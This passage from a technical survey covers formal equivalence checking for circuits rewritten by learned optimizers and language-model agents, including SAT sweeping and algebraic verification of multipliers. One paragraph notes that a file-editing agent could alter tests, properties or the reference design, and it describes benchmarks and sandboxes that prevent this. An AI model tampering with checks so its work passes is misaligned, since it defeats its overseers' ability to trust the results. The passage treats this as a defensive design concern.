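A commercial equivalence checker determines whether the two sides agree in each of 2,048 cases. ROVER then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the widths and signs, that reproduces all the checker's results.

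ROVER then applies the same tree to signals wider than 8 bits, for which it has no proof. Coward and colleagues never saw this fail, but they also check the finished circuit, because a single invalid rewrite would put a wrong expression into the e-graph and make every design in it untrustworthy.

The e-graph helps with this check because it records every step. ROVER can write out a chain of intermediate designs, each differing from the previous one by a single rewrite, and the equivalence checker then tests each neighbouring pair. If every pair is equivalent, so are the first and last designs. For two of the nine benchmarks, the checker had no result after several hours when it compared the original and final designs directly, but it finished in seconds with the chain.

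A free edit by a language model has no such chain, so the checker has to compare the original and edited circuits in one step. The stepwise system of Li, Mandell and Pan, mentioned in the first section, avoids this by proving each of the model's decisions separately.

ROVER reduced the area of a shift-and-multiply circuit by 63 per cent and that of an Intel media-processing circuit by 50 per cent, at the tightest delay that both versions could meet. The media circuit result was comparable to an expert's manual work. But two circuits that multiply by constants became 40 per cent larger at such tight delays, because ROVER's estimate covers only area. Coward and colleagues also found that changes with no effect on the function, such as renaming a variable, can alter the synthesized area by up to 15 per cent, so smaller differences in a single design may be noise.

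The price of safe rules is that some good designs are out of reach. One benchmark asks for 7x, 19x and 31x. The smallest solution needs only three additions or subtractions, because

19x = (31x + 7x) / 2.

None of ROVER's rules leads to this trick, so its circuit uses four. A language model could write the formula directly, and an equivalence check would accept it.

ASPEN, by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), tries to combine the two approaches. Arnold and colleagues describe it as using a language model to guide e-graph rewriting of arithmetic code. As long as the model only influences which proved rules the program applies, its mistakes can make the circuit worse but not incorrect.

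### Systems that require a proof

Many recent systems let the language model edit the code freely and then require a formal proof of equivalence. The code usually contains registers, so these systems need sequential equivalence checking, which compares the outputs over time. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), for example, agents try to save power by stopping the clock for registers that don't need to change. Each version has to pass a sequential equivalence check against the original before the program measures its power. If the check fails, the program sends the error messages back to the agent, and if none of ten attempts is acceptable, it discards the agent's changes.

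Such a fallback is easy to arrange because the starting design is already correct. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits a netlist into small blocks of logic and has an agent rewrite each as readable code. If the proof for a block fails, the agent receives a counterexample and may try twice more. If those attempts also fail, the block keeps its original gates, so the code is longer but still correct. The two proofs for the complete design take a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds.

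An agent that can edit files might also change the reference or the test program. PrefixRL's agent could not, because it could only edit a grid of nodes. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for hardware agents, disqualifies any agent that modifies the tests, the formal properties, the timing limits or the original design. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meta-RTL*, where one language model rewrites the program that directs a second model's search, and the equivalence checker and the scoring run in a separate environment that neither model can access.

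Xiong and colleagues compared their system, Meta-RTL, with RTLScout and another agent, Dr. RTL, on 20 designs. Each system had 50 evaluations and about $6 per design, and every result needed a sequential equivalence proof. On a score that combines relative gains in timing and area, where 0 means no improvement, Meta-RTL averaged 0.26, Dr. RTL 0.19 and RTLScout 0.15. The comparison puts RTLScout at a disadvantage because Xiong and colleagues used only its code rewriting and left out its synthesis optimization. They had also developed Meta-RTL on these 20 designs, although its lead over Dr. RTL was larger on 10 new designs, at 0.27 to 0.14.

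The 10 new designs come from *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Its own optimizer accepts any candidate that passes every test case, with no proof step, and then ranks it by area times running time. *EvolVE* reports reductions of up to 66 per cent in the product of power, delay and area, compared with designs by contest participants. Without an equivalence check, part of this reduction could have come from changes to logic that the tests never exercised.

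In *ARES*, Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026) require each edit to match the original design on 10,000 random inputs and then pass a sequential equivalence proof. After synthesis, the gates must match on the same inputs, but there is no second proof. On three test designs, the product of area, power and delay fell by 18 to 34 per cent. The paper doesn't report how many edits passed the random tests but failed the proof, so it isn't clear how much the proof contributes.

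ARES achieved its largest reduction on a multiply-accumulate unit that a language model had drafted for number formats used in AI, cutting the product of area, power and delay by 72 per cent on average. The check was weaker in this case, because the outputs only had to stay within 0.1 per cent of a precise reference on 100,000 random blocks of numbers per format. An edit that makes rounding slightly less accurate can pass such a test, so some of the reduction may have come from lost accuracy. The draft was also very inefficient, and even after ARES had improved it, the average result was still worse than a published design that people had optimized by hand.

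Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *ChipArc*, counted the errors that tests had missed, though mostly in newly generated code rather than in rewrites of working designs. Their system had produced 448 designs that passed the official testbenches of the CVDP benchmark. They compared these with reference designs where available and reran the testbenches with different random inputs. At least 31 of the designs (7 per cent) were wrong. The true number may be higher, because only 216 had reference designs. New tests based on the counterexamples caught 22 of the 31.

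The ChipArc group also optimized an accelerator for greatest common divisors and RSA encryption, reducing its area by 68 per cent compared with a first version written by a language model. A formal check found an error in how the accelerator exchanges signals with its surroundings. The functional tests and 24 further regression tests had missed this error. The formal check was bounded, meaning that it covered every input sequence up to a certain number of clock ticks, so it could have missed errors that take longer to appear.

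## How a computer decides whether two circuits are equivalent

The equivalence checks used with these optimizers range from exhaustive simulation, which is simple but limited to small circuits, to formal proofs with a SAT solver.

### Trying every input

| Circuit | Input bits | Possible inputs | Time at a billion inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-by-8-bit multiplier | 16 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
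| 16-by-16-bit multiplier | 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 32-by-32-bit multiplier | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |

To reach high speeds, a simulator handles many inputs in parallel. A processor's AND instruction works on 64 pairs of bits at once, so one instruction can compute an AND gate for 64 different inputs. The eight inputs of a full adder fit into a single byte. Here are the correct carry and the faulty version from the first section, with one column for each input:

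```
x1                  = 00001111
x2                  = 00110011
x3                  = 01010101
correct carry       = 00010111
x1 AND (x2 OR x3)   = 00000111
XOR of the carries  = 00010000
```

The 1 in the last line is in the column for 0, 1, 1, which is the counterexample. The computer has tested all eight inputs with only a few instructions.

A billion inputs per second is optimistic for one processor core. In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated circuits with 32 input bits and about 1,300 to 2,300 gates on all 2^32 inputs in 60 to 132 seconds, or 32 to 72 million inputs per second. Even at the faster rate, 2^64 inputs would take more than 8,000 years. The values of a single gate on 2^32 inputs fill half a gigabyte of memory, so the team simulates the inputs in blocks. They estimate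 that a circuit with 40 input bits would take about half a day.

The blocks are independent, so many processors can share the work. A million processors, each handling a billion inputs per second, would finish checking the 32-bit multiplier in about five hours. A 64-bit multiplier would take them 2^64 times as long.

### A miter as a list of clauses

A SAT solver can rule out many inputs in one step. Take two circuits for the XOR of x and y. The reference circuit is a single XOR gate with output f. The candidate uses three gates:

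```
u = x OR y
v = x AND y
g = u AND NOT v
```

The miter compares f and g with an XOR gate. If the circuits have several outputs, it compares each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate and combines the results with an OR.

Most SAT solvers need the miter as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of conditions of which at least one must hold. With ¬ for NOT, the clause (u ∨ ¬x) requires that u is 1 or x is 0, so it excludes the case where x is 1 and u is 0, which an OR gate can't produce. Each gate becomes three or four clauses:

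```
f = x XOR y      (¬f ∨ x ∨ y)  (¬f ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y)  (f ∨ ¬x ∨ y)  (f ∨ x ∨ ¬y)
u = x OR y       (¬u ∨ x ∨ y)  (u ∨ ¬x)  (u ∨ ¬y)
v = x AND y      (¬v ∨ x)  (¬v ∨ y)  (v ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y)
g = u AND NOT v  (¬g ∨ u)  (¬g ∨ ¬v)  (g ∨ ¬u ∨ v)
f and g differ   (f ∨ g)  (¬f ∨ ¬g)
```

Averkov and colleagues' Cirbo also uses this method, the Tseitin translation. The list of clauses grows in proportion to the number of gates, whereas a truth table doubles in size with every added input.

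Suppose an optimizer wrongly saves two gates by dropping v and using u as the output. The clauses for v and g disappear, and the last line becomes (f ∨ u) and (¬f ∨ ¬u). The solver tries f = 0, and (f ∨ u) forces u = 1. It then tries x = 1, and (f ∨ ¬x ∨ y) forces y = 1. All nine remaining clauses hold, so x = 1, y = 1 is a counterexample, where the reference outputs 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1.

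With the correct candidate, every attempt fails:

| Values tried | Values that follow | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1, x = 1 | g = 0, y = 0, u = 1, v = 0 | (g ∨ ¬u ∨ v) |
| f = 1, x = 0 | g = 0, y = 1, u = 1, v = 0 | (g ∨ ¬u ∨ v) |
| f = 0, x = 1 | g = 1, u = 1, v = 0, y = 1 | (v ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) |
| f = 0, x = 0 | g = 1, u = 1, v = 0, y = 0 | (¬u ∨ x ∨ y) |

No other combination of f and x exists, so the circuits are equivalent. With two inputs, this is no quicker than trying all four combinations, but a modern solver also learns new clauses from the contradictions it finds. After the first row, it traces the contradiction to f = 1 and x = 1 and adds the clause (¬f ∨ ¬x). In a large circuit, one short learned clause can exclude billions of input combinations.

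The choice of clauses can greatly affect solving time. An and-inverter graph splits each XOR into three AND gates, which hides the XOR from the solver. *Clausal Congruence Closure* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) compares two translations of the same benchmark miter. Kissat, one of the best SAT solvers, took 4,586 seconds when each AND gate had its own clauses, and 1.8 seconds when the translation detected XORs and multiplexers (gates that select one of two inputs) and gave them their own clauses.

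### Decision diagrams

Until about 2000, equivalence checkers relied mainly on binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram computes a function by testing one input at a time, always in the same order. For XOR, it tests x and then y:

```
x = 0:  test y;  0 gives 0,  1 gives 1
x = 1:  test y;  0 gives 1,  1 gives 0
```

The program merges identical parts of the diagram and removes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given order of inputs, every function then has exactly one diagram. To compare two circuits, the program builds both diagrams and checks whether they are the same. The single XOR gate and the three-gate version both give the diagram above, which has three tests. The faulty version's diagram has only two tests, because x = 1 leads straight to the output 1.

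Comparing the diagrams is trivial, but they may not fit into memory. Their size can depend heavily on the order of the inputs. For example, a diagram for the last carry of a 32-bit adder needs fewer than 100 tests if it tests the digits column by column from the right, because it only has to keep track of one carry. If it tests all 32 digits of one number first, it has to distinguish 2^32 values before it reaches the other number. For some functions, including multiplication, no order keeps the diagram small. SAT solvers need far less memory on large circuits and have gradually replaced the diagrams.

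### SAT sweeping

When a SAT solver receives the whole miter as one list of clauses, the list doesn't mark which parts of the two circuits match. SAT sweeping first finds the matching parts and merges them, working from the inputs towards the outputs.

It starts by simulating random inputs, usually thousands of them. The table shows four (001, 010, 011 and 101) for the five-gate full adder from the first section and the textbook version:

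| Five-gate version | Values | Textbook version | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = x1 XOR x2 | 0111 | p = x1 XOR x2 | 0111 |
| b = x2 XOR x3 | 1101 | q = x1 AND x2 | 0000 |
| c = a OR b | 1111 | r = x3 AND p | 0011 |
| sum = a XOR x3 | 1100 | s = p XOR x3 | 1100 |
| carry = c XOR sum | 0011 | k = q OR r | 0011 |

Points with the same values form a group. Here a goes with p, sum with s, and carry with r and k. Two points in different groups can't be equivalent, because their values differ for at least one input. *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023) explains that this saves a great deal of work, since the solver would otherwise have to compare every possible pair. A circuit with 10,000 internal points has about 50 million pairs.

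The program then deals with the groups one pair at a time:

1. The solver proves that a and p never differ, and the program merges them into one point.
2. Both sum and s are now the XOR of this merged point and x3, so the program can merge them without calling the solver.
3. The solver compares r with carry and finds the input 110, where r is 0 and carry is 1. The program simulates this input too, which splits r off from the other two.
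4. The solver proves that carry and k are equivalent. Both outputs of the two adders have now merged, so the miter always outputs 0.

Checking a wrong guess takes one call to the solver, and the counterexample may also split other groups. In practice, most guesses are wrong. Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) built sweeping into the solver Kissat in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*. On three sets of hardware benchmarks, 91 to 95 per cent of the calls produced a counterexample instead of a proof.

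The few proofs that succeed can make the remaining problem much smaller. *FORWORD* (2025) merges whole binary numbers instead of single bits. When it compared circuits for AES encryption, merging about half of the points made the rest of the proof trivial.

Sweeping can get stuck on a single pair, often one with long chains of XOR gates. An AND gate outputs 0 as soon as one input is 0, but an XOR gate's output is unknown until the solver has fixed every input. The solver can therefore deduce little from a partial guess, as Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*. Exhaustive simulation avoids this problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers agree, while simulation took four minutes.

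The program HybridCEC chooses between a SAT solver and exhaustive simulation for each pair, based on how many XOR chains it contains. In a test of both methods on 48 pairs from one industrial miter, the SAT solver could not settle ten of the pairs within an hour, while simulation settled each of these in 3 to 132 seconds. Simulation failed on 16 other pairs, which had 36 to 96 inputs, and the solver settled each of those in less than a hundredth of a second.

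### Hard in general, often quick in practice

Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. The "co" means that a "no" answer always has short evidence, which here is a counterexample. Nobody knows a form of evidence for equivalence that is always short.

Checking equivalence is hard because a method that was fast for every pair of circuits would also quickly solve every case of SAT, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a logical formula true. Any such formula can be turned into a circuit and compared with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two are equivalent exactly when no input makes the formula true. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that an efficient algorithm for SAT exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

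This result is about the worst case. Formulas from real applications are usually much easier, and Green and colleagues write that modern solvers can handle some with millions of variables. In equivalence checking, it also helps that one circuit is usually derived from the other. Most optimization passes change a few gates at a time and leave many internal signals unchanged, so sweeping finds plenty of points to merge.

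A solver has to look for this shared structure, or it may fail on even the most obvious cases. Biere and colleagues took 341 circuits and compared each with an exact copy of itself. MiniSat, an older solver, could not solve 44 of these cases within 5,000 seconds each. Kissat, which matches identical gates before it starts searching, solved them all almost instantly. Without the matching, the clauses Kissat learned had about 45 conditions on average, while the clauses in the proofs it found with matching had about two.

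### When the optimizer rebuilds the circuit

An optimizer that restructures a circuit heavily can remove some or all of this advantage, depending on the kind of circuit. Every legal prefix graph computes the same carries, so any two prefix adders share a signal in every column. This probably helps explain why Jayasuriya and colleagues could obtain formal proofs for their learned adders. Two multipliers with different compressor trees share the partial products and the final result, but may share few of the intermediate sums.

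Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *ReVEAL*, measured this effect. They optimized a 64-bit multiplier with ABC and compared it with several correct reference circuits:

| Reference circuit | Time for the check |
|---|---|
| Same compressor tree and same final adder (Brent–Kung) | 3.0 s |
| Same tree, ripple-carry adder | 3.4 s |
| Same tree, Ladner–Fischer adder | 33 s |
| Same tree, Kogge–Stone adder | 232 s |
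| Same tree, carry look-ahead adder | 5,083 s |
| Three other compressor trees | no result |

These reference circuits all compute the same product, but the proof time varies by a factor of more than a thousand. A proof can be slow even when the circuits share carries, as the slow cases with a different adder show.

Checking a multiplier against a reference is faster when the two have a similar structure, so Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize the structure of an optimized multiplier. Their program then picks a reference with the same structure from a library of multipliers that the team had already verified with algebraic methods. If the network misidentifies the structure, the check takes longer or fails, but it doesn't accept a wrong circuit.

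Another remedy is to keep the intermediate versions of a design and compare each with the next, as Coward and colleagues do with ROVER. This works better for optimizers that take small steps, such as an agent that chooses synthesis passes, than for a language model that edits the design freely. Small functions don't need these remedies, because exhaustive simulation takes the same time whether or not the circuits are similar. For example, a computer can compare two very different circuits for the sine of a 16-bit number on all 65,536 inputs.

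### Recent measurements

The table below lists how many equivalences each checker proved within the time limit. It includes the ABC command used, because ABC has several checking commands.

| Source | Circuit pairs | Time limit | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biere and colleagues | 341 hardware models from 2012 and their optimized versions | 5,000 s | Kissat 336, ABC fraig 335 |
| Biere and colleagues | 324 hardware models from 2020 and their optimized versions | 5,000 s | ABC fraig 320, Kissat 309 |
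| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | 50 industrial circuits with adders and multipliers | 3,600 s | HybridCEC 45, SAT solver alone 26, ABC &cec 25, decision diagrams 23 |
| Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues | 64 optimized 64-bit multipliers and references with the same structure | 3,600 s | ABC &cec 64, Kissat 64, ABC fraig 36 |

For ordinary logic that ABC has optimized, the best checkers succeed in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. Success is much less predictable for arithmetic circuits. ABC's &cec command proved equivalence for only half of the industrial circuits. It did so for all of the 64-bit multipliers, in an average of 8.5 seconds, because each multiplier's reference had the right structure. ABC's fraig command did well on the hardware models and poorly on the multipliers. It therefore makes sense to run several checkers in parallel and stop when one finishes.

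These benchmarks come from industry or from ABC's own passes, so they don't measure how well the checkers would work on circuits from learned optimizers, which may share less structure with the original circuits.

Zhu and colleagues prepare the miter so that the solver can find the shared structure more easily. Their program groups the gates of both circuits into small truth tables with two to four inputs and tries to place the group boundaries at corresponding points in the two. It also keeps XOR gates recognizable and simplifies their equations by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. With this preparation, Kissat's average time fell from 494 to 42 seconds and that of ABC's cec command from 277 to 93, counting each failure as 7,200 seconds, twice the time limit. The number of solved cases hardly changed for either (1,729 to 1,731 for Kissat, and 1,735 both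 times for ABC), so for the best tools the gain was mainly in speed. CaDiCaL, another SAT solver, solved 1,723 cases, up from 1,530.

Language models can also write the solvers. Green and colleagues had a coding agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. On average, the specialized solvers were about five times as fast as past competition winners, including the time to check their answers. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred of these prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. Nobody has to trust the generated code, because each answer comes with either an input that makes the formula true or a proof certificate that no such input exists.

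### Equivalent, different or no answer

An equivalence check with a time limit can prove the circuits equivalent, find a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Crashing or running out of memory also counts as stopping without an answer. If a checker proves 63 of a multiplier's 64 output bits correct and runs out of time on the last one, the check of the whole multiplier ends without an answer.

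A SAT sweeping program has to make the same distinction inside the circuit. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes a sweeper that splits its groups only when the solver returns a real counterexample. When the solver reaches its limit, the safe choice is to leave the two points unmerged. The simplified miter still represents the original comparison correctly, but it is larger than necessary, which may make later proofs harder.

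When the equivalence checker stops without an answer, an optimizer can reject the candidate circuit, as Vasicek and Sekanina's evolutionary search does. If the checker works correctly, the optimizer never accepts a wrong circuit this way. At worst, it misses a better circuit and continues from the current one.

A circuit that is still undecided after an hour of checking is less likely to be wrong, because checkers usually find faults much faster than they find proofs. Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues planted faults in optimized 64-bit multipliers by rewiring three gates in each. ABC found a counterexample in 0.05 seconds on average and always within 2 seconds. However, they kept only faults that random simulation could detect. A fault triggered as rarely as the Pentium's could take far longer to find, so an undecided circuit may still be wrong.

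If an optimizer accepted every circuit whose equivalence check ran out of time, it would tend to accumulate faulty circuits, because it favours small ones and leaving out the logic for a rare case makes a circuit smaller.

Rejecting undecided circuits limits the search, because the checker proves equivalence most easily for circuits that resemble the reference. The optimizer therefore loses some of the designs that differ most from it. A longer time limit lets the checker prove some of these equivalent but leaves time for fewer candidates. The optimizer can instead use a short limit during the search and save the most promising undecided circuits for a longer check at the end, as long as it doesn't build on them before they pass.

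## Why multipliers are hard to check, and the algebraic methods that help

An equivalence check of two correct multipliers often ends without an answer, so researchers have built checkers specifically for multipliers. These checkers turn the gates into equations between whole numbers instead of searching through combinations of bits.

### Why the general methods fail

In *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, Bryant (1991) proved that decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the width of the numbers, whatever the order of the inputs. Every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so whichever bits the diagram tests first, most of them still affect partial products with bits it tests later.

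SAT solvers often take too long on multipliers. According to *Formal Verification of Multiplier Circuits using Computer Algebra* (Kaufmann, 2020), the results on many multiplier problems submitted to the 2016 SAT Competition suggested that every proof of the kind these solvers produce would have to be exponentially long. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) disproved this for basic laws such as x × y = y × x by showing that they have much shorter proofs. But the solvers' running times suggest that they are slow because they don't find these shorter proofs.

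SAT sweeping helps little if the two multipliers' compressor trees differ. Suppose one tree starts by adding rows 1, 2 and 3 of the partial products, and the other starts with rows 2, 3 and 4. Their intermediate sums are different numbers, so sweeping finds few equivalent signals to merge before the final outputs.

### Circuits as polynomials

Algebraic checking treats 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers and writes every gate as a polynomial:

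```
NOT x    = 1 − x
x AND y  = xy
x OR y   = x + y − xy
x XOR y  = x + y − 2xy
```

Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the program can replace x² with x wherever it occurs. A half adder has the carry c = xy and the sum s = x + y − 2xy. Its output as a number is therefore

2c + s = 2xy + x + y − 2xy = x + y.

The products cancel, which proves the half adder correct for all four inputs at once.

The specification of a multiplier is a polynomial too: the output number minus the product of the input numbers, which must always be 0. For two-bit numbers it is

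8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀).

A two-bit multiplier can consist of four AND gates for the partial products and two half adders:

```
p = a0b0    q = a1b0    r = a0b1    t = a1b1
s0 = p
s1 = q XOR r    c  = q AND r
s2 = t XOR c    s3 = t AND c
```

The program starts at the outputs and replaces each signal with its gate's polynomial until only input bits remain:

```
8s3 + 4s2 + 2s1 + s0
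  = 8tc + 4(t + c − 2tc) + 2s1 + s0
  = 4t + 4c + 2s1 + s0
  = 4t + 4qr + 2(q + r − 2qr) + s0
  = 4t + 2q + 2r + s0
  = 4a1b1 + 2a1b0 + 2a0b1 + a0b0
```

The last line equals (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀), so the specification reduces to 0 and the circuit is correct.

If s₁ came from an OR gate instead of an XOR gate, the term 2qr, or 2a₀a₁b₀b₁, would be left over. This term equals 2 when all four input bits are 1, so the circuit would compute 3 × 3 as 11. The program can always get a counterexample from a non-zero remainder. It takes a term with the fewest variables, sets those variables to 1 and sets all other inputs to 0, which makes every other term zero. The circuit is therefore correct exactly when the remainder is zero. The method doesn't need a reference circuit, because the specification is the formula for multiplication.

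### How the polynomials blow up

The polynomials in the example stay short because the program replaces both outputs of a half adder together. Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) point out in *Avoiding Big Integers* that intermediate results in large circuits often have millions of terms.

Fast final adders are a common cause, because they compute carries with long chains of OR gates. The polynomial for x₁ OR x₂ OR … OR xₙ is

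1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ),

which has 2^n − 1 terms when multiplied out. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million.

Many other terms always equal 0, but they cancel only after the program has expanded them. A half adder's sum s is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its carry c is 1 when both are, so the product sc is always 0. Until the program replaces s and c with expressions in the inputs, the term sc remains and can produce many more terms. *Towards Formal Verification of Optimized and Industrial Multipliers* lists the early removal of such terms, called vanishing monomials, among the main reasons algebraic checking has succeeded.

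Logic synthesis makes the blow-up worse. ABC rewrites small groups of gates regardless of which adder they belong to. It may merge the end of the compressor tree with the start of the final adder, or share gates between a full adder and the surrounding logic. The circuit still multiplies correctly, but some of the original sum and carry signals may no longer exist.

Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, measured this effect on 310 64-bit multipliers, before and after optimization with two of ABC's recipes. Each check could take up to 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many multipliers each algebraic checker proved correct:

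| Checker | Not optimized | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

### Finding the adders again

Checkers can recover many of the adders by looking at what the signals compute. For each signal, the program lists small sets of up to three other signals that determine its value and works out the truth tables. If one signal is the XOR of x, y and z and another is 1 when at least two of them are 1, the two signals are the outputs of a full adder, however the gates between them are arranged. The program can then use the equation

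2c + s = x + y + z,

which contains no products and so can't cause a blow-up. The same equation guarantees that learned compressor trees multiply correctly.

Adders that share gates with other logic are harder to recover. If a signal inside a possible full adder also feeds other logic, extracting the full adder requires duplicating gates, which can hide a half adder. Arisca rejects such full adders and looks for the half adders instead. On a standard set of multipliers, it found an average of 1,125 half adders per circuit, compared with 1,022 for the software library that earlier checkers used.

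Arisca also tries each substitution and undoes it if the polynomial grows too much. The best settings vary from circuit to circuit, so Arisca runs several in parallel. No single setting was the fastest for more than 82 of the 310 unoptimized multipliers.

The recovery step can introduce errors. Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0, which AC-Refiner's developers used for their proofs, reports some correct multipliers as wrong because it changes the circuit's function while extracting adders. These errors only make the optimizer lose a good design. But a checker that alters the circuit first could also accept a wrong multiplier, unless it proves that the change preserves the circuit's function.

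### Combining algebra with a SAT solver

The OR chains in fast adders are hard for algebraic methods to handle, but SAT solvers can usually compare two adders quickly. In *Verifying Large Multipliers by Combining SAT and Computer Algebra*, Kaufmann, Armin Biere and Manuel Kauers (2019) therefore combined the two methods. Their program, AMulet, replaces the fast final adder with a ripple-carry adder. A SAT solver proves that the two adders are equivalent, and an algebraic method proves that the simplified multiplier is correct. Together, the two proofs show that the original multiplier is correct.

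Kaufmann reports that this method verified multipliers for numbers of up to 2,048 bits. In her 2020 test on 192 architectures of 64-bit multipliers, AMulet proved 150 correct within five minutes each. AMulet's successor proved all 192 correct, replacing the final adder in 144 of them (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026, *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*). The method must find where the final adder begins, but optimization blurs this boundary, which explains AMulet's low scores in the table above.

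Hofstadler and colleagues' program, TalisMan2.0, relies less on recognizing familiar structures. It takes a small part of the circuit, collects sample values of its signals and looks for a linear equation that fits them all. For a half adder, the samples might be:

| x | y | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only x + y − s − 2c = 0 and its multiples fit all three rows. A SAT solver then tries to prove the equation for this part of the circuit. If the guess is wrong, the solver's counterexample becomes another sample, and the program guesses again. The program uses only equations that the solver has proved. If it finds no suitable equation, it tries larger parts of the circuit before going back to ordinary substitution.

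The choice of samples matters because some signals are almost always 0. The AND of 30 independent inputs is 1 for only about one in a billion random input assignments, so it would look like a constant 0 in random samples. TalisMan2.0 uses a sampling program that covers such rare cases better. When TalisMan2.0 used simple random samples instead, it failed on 24 of its 207 test circuits.

The specification of a 64-bit multiplier also has coefficients of up to 2^127, too large for a processor to handle in one step. TalisMan2.0 therefore calculates with remainders after division by eight different primes of about 16 bits each. If the difference between the circuit's output and the correct answer has remainder 0 for every prime, it is a multiple of the primes' product. That product is larger than any possible difference, so the difference must be 0.

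TalisMan2.0 was the only program in the comparison to prove all 207 circuits correct within the limit of 300 seconds each. It took between 2 and 88 seconds on the 15 examples that Hofstadler and colleagues list in detail, all 64 bits wide. The result is limited evidence about optimized multipliers, because only 15 of the 207 circuits had gone through logic synthesis. The synthesized circuits all came from the same simple architecture, at widths of 32, 64 and 128 bits.

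### Rewriting inside a theorem prover

Temel (2022), in *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2*, describes a method that rewrites formulas instead of expanding polynomials. It uses two functions of a whole number: s(x), the remainder after division by 2, and c(x), half of x rounded down. A full adder outputs s(x + y + z) and c(x + y + z). A multiplier contains many such functions nested inside each other, and two of the main rules simplify them:

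s(s(x) + y) = s(x + y)

c(s(x) + y) = c(x + y) − c(x)

For x = 3 and y = 1, the left side of the second rule is c(1 + 1) = 1, and the right side is c(4) − c(3) = 2 − 1 = 1. The program applies such rules repeatedly to put every output bit into a fixed form that does not depend on the order in which the tree added the rows. It puts the specification into the same form and checks that the two are identical.

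The program runs inside ACL2, a theorem prover, and Temel used ACL2 to prove that the rules and the code that applies them never change a formula's value. A bug in the rewriting code therefore can't produce a false proof, as long as ACL2 itself is sound. The program verified a 1,024-bit multiplier with Booth encoding and a Wallace tree in five minutes. At that width, it was on average about 40 times as fast as the best earlier program.

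The main limitation of this kind of rewriting is that it requires the locations of the adders. In Temel's version, the hardware code has to describe each adder as a separate module, and the program rewrites those modules first. Li and colleagues write that this kind of rewriting doesn't work on netlists that have lost the module boundaries. It is therefore better suited to the register-transfer code that an optimizer generates than to the gate-level netlists that synthesis produces.

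### A neural network that picks the reference

ReVEAL, a December 2025 program by Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, uses a neural network to choose the reference multiplier. It works on optimized netlists without visible boundaries. Its library has 64 reference multipliers for each bit width, all proved correct with AMulet before optimization.

ReVEAL uses a fixed rule to identify how the circuit forms its partial products. A neural network then identifies the compressor tree from only the gates behind the eight lowest output bits, and the final adder from gates close to the highest output bits. These parts of the circuit look similar at every width, so a network trained on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits also works at 128 bits. In tests, it always identified the compressor tree correctly. Its first guess for the final adder was right 85 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses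 was right 98 per cent of the time. ReVEAL therefore runs three checkers in parallel, one for each guess, and stops at the first conclusive result.

Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues tested 64 architectures of 128-bit multipliers, with a limit of one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each check:

| Checker | Proved after dc2 | Proved after resyn3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReVEAL | 64 | 63 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 39 | 45 |
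| RevSCA-2.0 | 26 | 44 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 3 | 8 |

After resyn3, the median equivalence check took 83 seconds, and 13 of the 64 took less than 10 seconds. The four multipliers with a simple partial product stage and a carry look-ahead final adder took 17 to 82 minutes, and the slowest of these was the one that missed the time limit. On eight 128-bit multipliers that ABC had optimized more heavily, ReVEAL took 25 to 212 seconds. RefSCAT, a program that reconstructs a reference from the adders it recognizes, took 127 to 2,519 seconds on the same designs, according to its developers' measurements.

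A wrong guess can't lead to a false proof, because the argument consists of two steps that don't involve the network:

1. The reference computes A × B, which algebra has proved.
2. The netlist computes the same function as the reference, which the equivalence checker has to prove.

Every reference in the library is a correct multiplier, so a proof against any of them is valid. But checking a circuit against a poorly matched reference can take much longer or give no result, as the 64-bit comparison in the previous section showed.

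### Which machine-designed multipliers these methods can check

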